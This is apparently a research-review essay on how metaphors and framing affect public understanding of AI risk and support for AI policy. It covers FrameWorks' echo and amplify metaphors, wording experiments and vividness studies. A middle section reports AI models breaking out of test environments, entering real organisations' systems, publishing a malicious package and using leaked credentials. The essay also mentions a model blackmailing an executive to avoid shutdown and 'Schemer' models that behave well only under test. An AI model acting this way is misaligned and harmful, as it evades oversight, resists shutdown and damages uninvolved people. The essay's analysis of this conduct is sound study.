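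*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that people rarely named a metaphor they had read as an influence on them, and that it influenced even those who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read. A voter swayed this way would struggle to explain the inference to someone else or notice where the comparison fails.

A follow-up study found no effect of the metaphor. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) describes four experiments that included a version of the report with no metaphor for crime. They also included versions without the original's supporting imagery, in which the city's "defense systems" had weakened and it had "succumbed". Support for enforcement rose after people read about crime, whichever version they read, so the information on its own had changed opinion.

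In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated two earlier sets of studies, with data from 2008 to 2011, and again found that the metaphors made a difference. They also noted that public opinion on an issue shifts as news coverage of it rises and falls, so the baseline for measuring a metaphor's effect shifts too. Opinion on AI has changed much faster, and a metaphor that changed minds in 2023 may have little effect on people who have since heard it many times.

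If the crime results hold, the choice of analogy should affect which AI policy people prefer, even if they couldn't say why. Comparing AI to a new drug should increase support for testing before release, and comparing it to a nuclear weapon should increase support for inspections and treaties, or perhaps for an arms race. But everyone who read about Addison could accept that the city had a problem and only had to choose a remedy, while someone who reads that AI is like a nuclear weapon may deny that there is a problem at all, since the worst harms lie in the future and experts disagree about them. Analogies may still influence views on AI more than views on policing, because most people hold their views on AI less firmly.

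### How much metaphor adds on average

If the true effect is small, we would expect one experiment to find it and another to find nothing. A meta-analysis gives a better estimate of its size by pooling the results of many experiments. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) compared metaphorical with literal messages and found an average correlation of r = 0.07 between reading a metaphor and changing one's attitude. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a similar figure, 0.09.

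Suppose a campaign sends a metaphorical leaflet to half of its readers and a literal one to the other half, and half of all readers end up in favour of a law. With an effect of size r, the share in favour is roughly (50 + 50r)% among those who read the metaphor and (50 − 50r)% among the rest. If r = 0.07, those shares are 53.5% and 46.5%. A difference of seven points could decide a close referendum, but most readers would have reached the same opinion with either leaflet.

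The best evidence on metaphor in political messages comes from a larger meta-analysis, Brugman and colleagues' *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (2019), which pooled 91 results from 34,783 people. Metaphors changed both beliefs and attitudes, and the effects were larger when a metaphor shaped the reasoning of the whole message than when only individual words differed. Reijnierse and colleagues used an effect of d = 0.27 standard deviations between groups from this meta-analysis to plan their greenhouse experiment. That converts to a correlation of about r = 0.13 (using r = d/√(d² + 4)), which is nearly twice Sopory and Dillard's figure but still small.

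If this holds for AI, a leaflet built around the analogy of an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a company should persuade more people than one that only calls AI "a genie". But a message built around a metaphor usually contains extra arguments, and these might account for the larger effect.

Sopory and Dillard reviewed six explanations for why metaphors might persuade. A metaphor might give pleasure, make the speaker seem more credible, leave the listener less able to argue back, demand the right amount of mental effort, make people think harder about the message, or organise its arguments better. The last two could well improve comprehension. A metaphor that persuades by pleasing people, or by taking up attention they would have used to think of objections, could leave comprehension unchanged or reduce it.

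The averages also cover a wide range of metaphors. In one of the climate experiments that Reijnierse and colleagues describe, people who read about a "war" on climate change felt more urgency and were more willing to change their habits than people who read about a "race" or simply an "issue". The "issue" version provided a comparison without a metaphor, which the original crime studies lacked. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on issue framing in general and call the effects of framing powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

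A striking metaphor can even make people more critical of an argument. Ervas and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors and Linguistic Intimacy in Ad Populum Arguments*, studied arguments that a conclusion is right because many people accept it. Participants were less willing to accept these arguments when the premises contained new, negative metaphors. Familiar, positive metaphors made them feel closer to the group and more inclined to agree. Many AI-risk comparisons are new and negative, and campaigners often use them alongside a claim that most of the public is worried. If this result carries over, comparing AI to a portal to something unknown could make readers examine that claim more critically.

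Small studies can easily miss effects of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about (2.8/r)² participants, or about 1,600 for r = 0.07 and 460 for r = 0.13. A trial that gives 200 people an AI analogy could therefore find no change in their support for a law even if the analogy is persuasive.

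## AI metaphors tested for both understanding and policy support

The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has come closest to testing AI metaphors for both understanding and motivation. Its brief for campaigners, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends two metaphors, that AI *echoes* society's biases and that it *amplifies* them. The researchers tested these and others on several thousand people, asking what they believed about AI and which policies they supported.

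These metaphors explain harm from bias, not from loss of control. FrameWorks' standard example is a police force that uses AI to decide where to send patrols. The system learns from past arrests, and because officers made many arrests in heavily policed Black neighbourhoods, it sends more patrols there. The study is still useful to anyone explaining AI risk, because its design problems would also arise with analogies to a gorilla or a garden, and because FrameWorks treats some beliefs about losing control of AI as misconceptions.

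### How FrameWorks tested them

The project grew out of FrameWorks Institute (2021), which looked at how Americans think about predictive algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care. For the new study, the researchers conducted 50 short interviews in December 2022, another 50 in August 2024, and six focus groups of six people each. They also ran a pilot survey of 250 people. They then ran three survey experiments, or waves, with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 US adults.

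The fieldwork is old for a study published in 2026, and its reported dates conflict. The methods supplement, also titled *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), puts all the testing between December 2022 and August 2024, but the survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, which would mean the surveys began five months before the testing did. FrameWorks also writes that the focus groups of August 2023 followed the first wave of surveys and helped refine later messages. Survey dates of July 2023 to March 2024 would fit that order, but this is a guess. On either dating, people answered well before the events of 2026, and opinion has changed since. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (2026), an article for The Contrarian by FrameWorks' chief executive, Nat Kendall-Taylor, cites a Gallup finding that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up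 from 27% in 2024.

In each wave, a computer randomly assigned people either to read one short message, shown for at least 30 seconds, or to a control group that went straight to the questions. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 225 people, so comparing one message with the control group involved about 450. That is roughly enough to detect an effect as large as the average Brugman and colleagues found for political metaphors, but too few to detect the smaller average Sopory and Dillard found.

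### Which metaphors survived

| Metaphor | The familiar thing | Where FrameWorks tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | A device that boosts sound and can distort it | 2022 interviews, waves 1 and 3 | Recommended |
| Steroids | Drugs that build muscle but have side effects | 2022 interviews | Dropped |
| Telescope | An instrument that enlarges an image and can distort it | 2022 interviews | Dropped |
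| Film plot | A viewer guessing how a romantic comedy will end | 2022 interviews | Dropped |
| Credit score | A forecast of whether someone will repay a loan | 2022 interviews | Dropped |
| Rigged game | Rules that always favour certain players | 2022 interviews | Dropped |
| Router saw | A saw that cuts a groove further and further off course | 2022 interviews | Dropped |
| Shredding | Paper torn into shreds and taped back together | Wave 1 | Dropped |
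| Echo | A sound that comes back after a delay | Wave 3, 2024 interviews | Recommended, together with a message about power |
| Data mining | Extracting something valuable from the ground | Wave 3 | Not recommended |

FrameWorks doesn't explain why it dropped each of the others, but some have obvious weaknesses. A credit score is a prediction based on data about people's past behaviour, so it is more an example of the problem than an analogy for it. A rigged game implies that somebody cheated, whereas FrameWorks wants people to see bias as a feature of society and its data, not the fault of a few bad programmers. The idea came back in wave 3 as a description of the American economy. The shredding metaphor might make readers think that a model keeps torn-up copies of documents and reassembles them on request.

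The amplifier text in the interviews was a proper analogy. It explained that an amplifier boosts sound but can overload and distort it, and that AI likewise "turns up the volume" of any bias in the data. The steroids and telescope texts followed almost the same template, which is a sensible way to compare metaphors. But the 50 interviews covered seven metaphors, so if each person saw only one, about seven people judged each.

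FrameWorks reports that interviewees could apply the amplifier metaphor to AI, with bias in place of sound. They also suggested remedies, including government regulation, better training for programmers, media literacy lessons for users, and notices on AI that relies on biased information. This is the study's best sign that a metaphor helped people reason, since they had to produce the ideas themselves. The evidence would be stronger if other interviewees had read the same facts without the metaphor and suggested fewer remedies.

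The amplifier metaphor also has limits. An amplifier makes a signal louder without choosing it, so a listener would expect clean data to produce fair decisions. In wave 2, FrameWorks tested a message that corrected this expectation by explaining that people can use even a well-trained system in harmful ways. Unlike an amplified sound, an echo is fainter than the original, which limits the echo metaphor too. FrameWorks suggests combining the two metaphors to describe AI as first repeating society's biases and then amplifying them.

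Little of the amplifier analogy was left in the survey texts, which use only the verb "amplify" and never mention sound, volume or a device. People commonly talk about amplifying fears, voices and problems without thinking of a loudspeaker. The FrameWorks Institute's August 2026 toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, restores the amplifier that "turns up the volume". Campaigners who follow the toolkit will be using a fuller comparison than the one the surveys tested.

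### What changed in people's answers

The figures are in Appendix F of the supplement. FrameWorks combined related questions into scores from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement) and compared each group with the group that read nothing.

| Message | Belief | Change from control | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify | AI is unbiased | −3.99 | Significant at the 5% level |
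| Amplify | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 | Marginal: significant only at the 10% level |
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 | Not significant |
| Echo + power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 | Significant at the 5% level |

FrameWorks labels these figures as percent change but doesn't say whether that means points on the 100-point scale or a percentage of the control group's score. If they are points, the effects are small. One step on a seven-point agreement scale is 100/6, or about 16.7 points, so a drop of 3.99 is the same as if about one reader in four moved one step, say from "neutral" to "somewhat disagree", while the rest didn't move. The effect of echo + power is about two-fifths of a step on average.

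Chance could also account for some of the significant results. Wave 3 compared 14 messages with the control group, so even five outcomes would mean 70 comparisons. If no message had any effect, about three or four of these would still pass the 5% threshold. FrameWorks doesn't report correcting for this, although its interviews and focus groups also support some of its advice.

The echo metaphor did very little on its own. The version that worked also told readers that powerful people have lots of control, that the rest of us have very little, and that AI echoes the interests of the powerful. Many readers might have agreed that AI causes harm after reading these political claims without the metaphor, so the result is weak support for the metaphor itself. FrameWorks is open about this pairing and advises campaigners to combine the metaphor with a message about power.

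Plainer messages did about as well as the amplify message. Two texts in wave 2 were named after the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", but their wording was nearly literal (AI is only as good as the data it's trained on). They lowered belief that AI is unbiased by 3.23 and 2.99 points. In wave 3, two plain accounts of the people who choose data, design systems and interpret results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.42 and 6.23 points, though one drop was only marginally significant. FrameWorks gives no figures for either metaphor on that misconception.

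All these scores measure agreement, which isn't quite the same as comprehension. Someone who has just read that biased outcomes "can cause real harm" can agree that biased AI harms minorities without knowing how. The questions on generative AI test comprehension somewhat better, because they include images and videos, which the echo text doesn't mention, so readers had to apply the idea to something new.

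FrameWorks' own health-care example shows that people's agreement with a claim about AI may reveal little about their understanding. In the text for one focus group, an insurer's AI uses past spending to estimate a patient's risk and therefore the need for extra care. Black families have historically spent less, so the AI labels Black patients high-risk and disqualifies them from extra care. The text has the mechanism backwards. If high risk means a greater need for care, high-risk patients should get more of it, and a system that judges need by spending would mistake low spending for low risk. A reader who learned the text's account would explain the process wrongly but still score full marks on a question about whether biased AI causes harm.

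In the pilot survey, all 250 people answered nine questions, read one of five definitions of AI, and answered the same questions again. Their answers improved, but nobody repeated the questions without reading a definition, so practice may explain part of the gain. Only 21% said their understanding had changed, and this share was highest among people who read the definition of AI as lacking any human-like awareness. These self-reports measure how much people felt they understood.

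### The missing results on policy

FrameWorks' surveys included a good set of motivation measures. In wave 1, people rated eight policy proposals, such as requiring two independent audits of a company's training data or creating a US Department of Artificial Intelligence. Later they rated ten, including a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm. FrameWorks also asked how much a candidate's stance on AI would affect people's votes, and in wave 1 had them rank bias in AI alongside issues such as cybersecurity and online harassment.

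Appendix F contains no results for any of them. The appendix collects data that support FrameWorks' recommendations, so a clear rise in support for regulation would have belonged there. Its absence suggests that the metaphors had little effect on policy preferences, though FrameWorks might have left the results out for other reasons. Campaigners can't tell from the published figures whether "echo" or "amplify" persuades anyone to support a law.

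The FrameWorks Institute is more confident in its publicity. On the web page for its *Methods Supplement* (2026), it describes the strategies as "proven" to shift public discourse and build support for a more equitable technological future. In the toolkit, it claims that presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation and oversight. Its published evidence for this claim comes mainly from interviews, in which people who read about power proposed data transparency and tighter rules for the industry.

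### Separating the metaphor from the facts

The control group read nothing, so the difference between it and the amplify group reflects the whole message, which defined AI, explained how biased data leads to biased results, warned of harm and used the verb "amplify." The brief suggests that the facts mattered. FrameWorks found that a definition alone wasn't enough to make people see that AI can be biased, and the amplify texts add several sentences about AI bias.

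The texts in wave 1 would allow a fairer comparison. Wave 1 had three kinds of message (definition only, amplify and shred), each in two versions. Version 2 added that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness.

| Comparison | What differs between the groups |
|---|---|
| Amplify 1 and no message | Definition, facts about bias, warning of harm, metaphor |
| Amplify 1 and Definition 1 | Facts about bias, warning of harm, metaphor |
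| Amplify 1 and Shred 1 | Metaphor, and some of the facts about bias |
| Amplify 2 and Shred 2 | The same, with the sentence on awareness in both |

Amplify and shred come closest. Both texts define AI in the same words, explain that it can't recognise its own faults, and end with real harm in society. Since FrameWorks assigned readers at random, it could compare these groups using data it already has. Averaging the two pairs would make the estimate more precise:

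effect of amplify over shred = ½[(A₁ − S₁) + (A₂ − S₂)],

where A and S are the average scores of the amplify and shred groups. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented but plausible figure), a single pair would need to differ by about 3.7 points to be significant at the 5% level, and the average of both by about 2.6.

The two texts aren't perfectly matched. The amplify text mentions bias five times and attributes it to biased data, while the shred text mentions it twice and attributes it to the algorithm. Since many of the questions were about bias, readers of the amplify text had an advantage. The study also compares one metaphor with another, as the crime studies did with the beast and the virus, so amplify could do better just because taping shreds together is a confusing image.

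The basic echo and amplify texts in Wave 3 are an even closer pair, nearly identical apart from the metaphor. Comparing them would show whether either verb works better. Neither comparison can show whether a metaphor works better than plain language. To test that, FrameWorks would have needed another version of Amplify 1, in which AI "can make bias in society worse" and people who rely on its results "end up making existing biases worse". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer to this design, with packets that describe an AI system in either human-like or neutral language.

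### Which answers count as misconceptions

Testing whether people understand AI requires deciding what they should believe about it, and FrameWorks has a definite view. It recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and saying that AI isn't aware or conscious like humans are. In interviews and focus groups, some people had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading that AI isn't conscious, they seemed reassured and began to discuss it as a technology that humans can control. FrameWorks counts this as a success because the definition helped correct the idea of AI as an intelligent being that "poses an existential threat".

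The case for this scoring rests partly on how metaphors affect who is held responsible. Bender and Inie (2026) argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that describing an automated system as an agent hides the people who build and use it. Kendall-Taylor similarly argues that if lawmakers talk about AI agents as if they were characters in *Terminator 2*, they will look for ways to keep the agents out or punish them instead of examining the companies that make them. He also thinks that calling AI unstoppable makes regulation seem pointless. He quotes a senator who compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream, and replies that people design and sell AI products and can regulate them.

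FrameWorks can also point out that its participants feared AI for a bad reason. People who expect a takeover because they think computers are becoming conscious have misunderstood both the technology and the warnings about it, so losing that belief improves their understanding.

People who warn about loss of control would say that someone who reasons "it isn't conscious, so it can't take over" has replaced one mistake with another. They don't think an AI system has to be conscious to be dangerous. Russell's coffee-fetching machine, for example, needs only a task to be dangerous. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee human control, which is what the "grown, not built" comparison is meant to convey. The echo metaphor suggests that it does, since an echo contains only words that someone shouted.

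The two sides also draw on different experts. The FrameWorks Institute's earlier brief, *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, was based on interviews with researchers and advocates about predictive algorithms. Those are the right people to ask about a system that scores families for a child welfare agency, but a panel chosen for its work on agents would probably have listed different misconceptions.

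*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents AI as a tool that we can and should remain in control of. They say the phrase "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it, which is a useful way to divide up the dispute. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", especially the idea that controlling it needs no technical breakthroughs, though its author thinks the essay's policy conclusions may be correct.

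FrameWorks' message about control also combines the same three kinds of claim: a description, a prescription and a prediction. It describes people as choosing an AI system's training data, and a survey can score whether respondents understand this. It also says people ought to stay in control, which almost everyone on both sides accepts, and predicts that they will, which experts dispute. If the message makes people less afraid of a takeover, it has changed their prediction. A researcher who records that change as better understanding is treating one side of the experts' dispute as the correct answer.

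| Survey statement | FrameWorks' key | Someone who warns of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms can't be biased | False | False |
| AI can develop a consciousness | False | Disputed, but the warning doesn't depend on it |
| AI does not need human input | False | False of building a system, but often true of each step it takes |
| Humans are involved in all aspects of AI | True | True only if "aspects" doesn't include each action |

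The first statement is a fair test for anyone. The other three would penalise some well-informed people, and the last two became much harder to score in 2026.

### "AI does not need human input" after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then checked its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic added a fourth case in September.

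Someone who argues that AI *does* need human input could point to several places where people were involved. People wrote the exercises, gave the models the goal of finding hidden data, and ran the tests without the safeguards that block hacking in released models. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

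Once a run had started, the models worked for about 10 to 34 hours with no human turns. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package in a public repository, and no person chose or approved the steps it took. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to find the money for a phone number but failed. It then found a free email service, published the package, and used credentials leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database.

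One of FrameWorks' wave 3 messages, that humans are eventually "required to interpret AI results and put them to use in the real world", now looks out of date. It fits a risk score on a social worker's screen, but in the Mythos 5 run, the model's output took effect in the real world before anyone had looked at it. The toolkit's current definition, in which AI finds patterns and uses them "to make predictions or support decisions", doesn't prepare readers for this either.

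The incidents are poor evidence of a takeover, however. Anthropic found that its models kept to the exercises they were given, never coordinated with other agents and didn't try to hide what they had done. The words people use for such events can make them sound more like a takeover than they were. Sinha (2026) objects to the metaphors of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency" in reports of the Hugging Face incident in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. "Breakout" fits OpenAI's case fairly well, since the models exploited a flaw to get out, but in Anthropic's three original cases the way out was already open.

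Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, goes further and argues that such incidents show the limits of AI's intelligence. A person whose plan kept running into surprises would question it, whereas a language model is a "plot extender" that continues the story it is in. One of Anthropic's models did stop when it concluded that its target was real, but when researchers replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. Archer's account may well be right, but it explains why an AI system did harm, and a listener who remembered only "not rogue" might think nothing had gone wrong.

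Anthropic, which made the models, changed its own explanation of the incidents. On July 30, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September 9, after further tests, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their task recklessly. A survey question written in August about whether the cause was a human mistake or the model's behaviour would have needed a different correct answer by then. A misconfigured network also can't explain every case. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, staff had deliberately switched on internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

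Narayanan and Kapoor's side has also changed its position, though not to the opposite view. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, says that AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis for alignment, while security specialists mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. It partly agrees with both. It says that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. It also concedes that the newsletter was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and it no longer treats controlling more capable agents as a solved problem. On this view, people *can* control AI if they invest enough in doing so, a more conditional message than the one that reassured FrameWorks' participants.

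A researcher could avoid most of the dispute by splitting "AI does not need human input" into several questions. For the Mythos 5 run, these could be whether a person chose the agent's task (yes), whether a person approved each step (no), whether the company could have prevented the harm by isolating the test machines (yes), and whether an AI system has to be conscious to do something its developers don't want (no). Kendall-Taylor and Russell could probably agree on all four answers. The researcher should ask separately whether respondents expect people to be able to stop much more capable systems, and mark no answer to that as correct.

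## What raises concern about AI: comparison, wording, vividness or content

FrameWorks' surveys couldn't separate the effects of the words "echo" and "amplify" from those of the facts around them, and the same problem arises with any alarming text. A leaflet that compares an AI system to a dishonest employee also tells readers that tests can miss bad behaviour, describes a machine in human terms and gives them a scene to picture. If they end up worried, the reason could be the comparison or any of these other features.

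### Human-like wording

Anthropomorphic language gives a machine human traits, such as by saying that a model thinks or decides. An experiment published in June 2026 tested whether such wording changes what people believe about AI. The researchers analysed answers from 815 US adults, 718 of whom read three articles about either language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films and products). Each set of articles had a human-like version and a neutral one. For the neutral version, the researchers replaced verbs that suggest a human mind and made people the ones who act, so that "AI is crafting content" might become "AI is being used to produce content". Participants answered survey questions before and after reading.

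The results are given as Bayes factors, which measure how many times as likely the data are with an effect as without one, or the reverse. A factor of 8 in favour of no effect means the data are eight times as likely without an effect as with one. The researchers treated factors below 3 as inconclusive and those above 10 as strong evidence.

With both technologies pooled, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect of human-like wording, by factors of between 3.8 and 9.2. The exception, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The differences themselves were tiny. For belief that people may lose control of AI, the pooled effect on a five-point scale was

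½(−0.29 − 0.75) − ½(−0.41 − 0.69) = 0.03 points,

where the first bracket holds the average changes among people who read the human-like versions and the second those among people who read the neutral ones.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers think plausible. Here they assumed that effects would typically be around half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a change of verbs. Among people who read about language models, the factor for confidence in safety testing was 3.08 in favour of no effect. If the researchers had assumed effects half that size, it would have been 1.69, which is inconclusive. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large effect of wording than against a small one. With 718 people, it could probably detect a correlation of about 0.10, so it might still miss an effect as small as the average that Sopory and Dillard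 found for metaphor. The researchers also note that human-like wording could influence people slowly, through years of headlines.

The experiment included a comprehension test but didn't use it to measure learning. After each article, participants answered three questions, such as which kind of neural network language models use, and the researchers excluded those who got too many wrong. Comparing everyone's scores before excluding anyone would have shown whether human-like wording helped people remember the articles.

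### Explicit warnings

The other 97 participants read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down.

| Average change on a five-point scale | Warnings | Language models, human-like | Language models, neutral | Recommendation systems, human-like | Recommendation systems, neutral |
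|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 |

After the warnings, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). The result on loss of control was inconclusive (1.5 in favour of no change), and agreement fell slightly. This is surprising because much of the packet is about loss of control.

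This is probably because the researchers asked different questions before and after. The earlier questions made claims that were easy to agree with, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI, while the later ones included the much stronger claim that people may one day be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but least after the warnings. All five groups started between 3.17 and 3.23. People who read the warnings finished at 3.07, those who read about language models at 2.88 or 2.81, and those who read about recommendation systems at under 2.5. The warnings may well have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been, but the researchers compared the answers of the 97 people who read them only with those people's earlier answers, and report no test of the difference between groups.

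They conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but the Doomsday packet differed from the others in more than substance. It compared AI to nuclear weapons, with the story of a Soviet officer who vetoed the use of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and compared models that behave well only under test to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. It also quoted a famous scientist who regretted his life's work and used a lot of human-like language. The experiment couldn't show whether one of these comparisons produced most of the packet's effect.

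In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi showed different participants headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and found that stories about existential risk raise concern about catastrophe. The separate groups make this cleaner evidence on the effect of content, but headlines about the end of humanity are presumably also more dramatic than headlines about bias, so vividness may have varied with content here too. Even after seeing the headlines about catastrophe, people remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses, according to the University of Zurich.

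Before and after reading the warnings, participants in the wording experiment also described a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. The researchers claim "strong evidence" that people used more of these phrases after the warnings, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds. The number may be a misprint for 2,671, which would fit their description, but this is a guess. Even if the increase was real, it may have occurred because the second picture was different from the first and prompted more human-like descriptions.

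### An eight-year-old hires a manager

Neither experiment tested an analogy on its own. Noah Wilson's pilot study, published in early 2025, came closer because one of its four texts was built around a single analogy, in which an eight-year-old has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) sorts the applicants into Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and Schemers, who want the money and power for themselves.

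The child could ask applicants to explain their plans, but can't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. If the child chose the applicant whose decisions most resembled their own, someone who acts like an eight-year-old would run the company. A Schemer could pass a trial period by behaving perfectly until it ends.

| Hiring (source) | Training (target) | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
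| Eight-year-old | People who train a powerful model | Only if the model is far more capable than they are |
| Interview or trial period | Training, which rewards good performance | Partly: an interview selects a finished adult, while training changes the model |
| No CVs or references | Developers can't easily read a model's aims | Largely |
| Saints, Sycophants and Schemers | Models that perform well for different reasons | Disputed: a model may have no long-term aims |

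Cotra warns that the analogy is imperfect and meant only to convey some intuitions. She also reports that people who are optimistic about alignment find it too anthropomorphic, because they expect advanced models to behave more like tools or to act out of habit. The wording experiment can't resolve this objection. An editor can change "the model decides" to "the model outputs", but this analogy wouldn't work without the human motives.

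Wilson's shortened version kept the applicants and explained what each part stands for. But Wilson left out the warning and introduced the analogy as showing why superintelligent AI will be "dangerous by default" unless safety research catches up. Cotra had presented that as a question on which opinions range from "made up" to near-certain extinction. This is an example of Barnett's complaint that illustrations turn into arguments as people pass them on.

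In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson surveyed 100 people in the US, 20 of them friends and family and 80 recruited online. Each read one text and said whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Wilson writes that 20 people read each text, but his percentages fit 25, which is also the number you get by dividing 100 people evenly among four texts.

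| Text | Average reading and answering time | Moderately or much more concerned | Moderately or much more supportive of regulation | Average concern score | Average support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 48% | 60% | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes goals literally | 3 min 5 s | 40% | 52% | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Eight-year-old analogy | 3 min 11 s | 52% | 56% | 1.36 | 1.60 |
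| Story of gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 68% | 68% | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The 52% and 56% for the analogy are 13 and 14 people out of 25. Wilson had no comparison group that read nothing and didn't measure concern beforehand, so the figures record how much people thought their concern had changed. The answer options were also skewed toward more concern. "Less concerned" scored −1 and "no change" 0, while slightly, moderately and much more concerned scored 1, 2 and 3. Someone who chose at random would report more concern 60% of the time and score (−1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/5 = 1 on average, compared with 1.36 for the people who read the analogy.

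Short explainers can probably raise concern about AI, since headlines did so in much larger experiments. Wilson calls this effect of explainers a definitive finding, but this design would have produced encouraging numbers even if the texts had little effect.

The closest text to compare with the analogy is the one about literal goals. It also explains how a capable system might come to act against people's interests, though it mentions King Midas and a genie. Thirteen people became moderately or much more concerned after the analogy and ten after the literal-goals text, and the average scores for supporting regulation were identical. Wilson found no statistically significant differences among the four texts in concern (p = 0.179) or support (p = 0.400), but with groups this small, the texts may still differ in their effects.

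The text about worried experts covers open letters, surveys and probabilities, but contains very little about why an AI system might go wrong. People who read it took half as long as those who read the analogy and reported at least as much concern, on average. If a larger study found the same, it would suggest that people can become concerned without learning how the danger arises.

Wilson began the project believing that sceptics mostly don't understand what the risks are. His two questions couldn't test this because neither was about what people had understood. When a reader pointed him to a similar project, Wilson replied that he had no plans for a follow-up and had moved on to running workshops for the public.

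### One victim or many

The story of gradual loss of control scored highest in Wilson's pilot, perhaps because it described particular incidents, such as AI systems robbing a bank together. A larger study tested one way of making a story more vivid. For Tabi Ward's honours thesis, she and her colleagues wrote short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, using ChatGPT for the first drafts. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. They tried to keep everything else the same, including length and tone.

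*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI before and after. Concern rose after every story, and rose slightly more after those about one person (coefficient −0.06 for statistical victims compared with identifiable ones, p = 0.016). If the coefficient is in points on the rating scale, the difference is equivalent to one reader in 17 moving up by one more point.

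To find out why, the researchers split the effect into parts. They attributed about −0.04 of the −0.06 to how vivid people found the story, almost none to how controllable the risk seemed, and −0.02 to neither. That remaining third wasn't statistically significant but may not be zero, so the results don't establish the researchers' claim that vividness fully explains the effect. The researchers also controlled which victim people read about but not how vivid the story felt to them, so someone who was already upset by a story might have rated it as more vivid for that reason.

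The post's main text and statistics indicate that people found stories about an identifiable victim more vivid. One caption describes the stories as *less* vivid, which is probably a mistake.

The post uses the experiment to recommend "compelling analogies", but none of the stories tested an analogy. Its example of this advice also fits the findings poorly. It contrasts a puzzling request, that an AI copy a strawberry cell by cell, with a passage in which AI systems earn money, rent more hardware and grow into a "population" of billions. The second passage is easier to imagine, but it has no victim and relies on a very large number, and in the experiment the less effective version was the one with numbers.

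Extinction is hard to make vivid in this way because it hasn't produced any victims. The most compelling story in the study, about someone harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only invented one; the others came from news reports. This is mildly encouraging for people writing about future dangers, though a nerve agent is frightening in any story. A takeover by AI also needs many more invented steps than a poisoning does, and each added detail gives people another reason for doubt even as it helps them picture the events. One reader of the study objected that specific scenarios of this kind seem to backfire.

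### AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war

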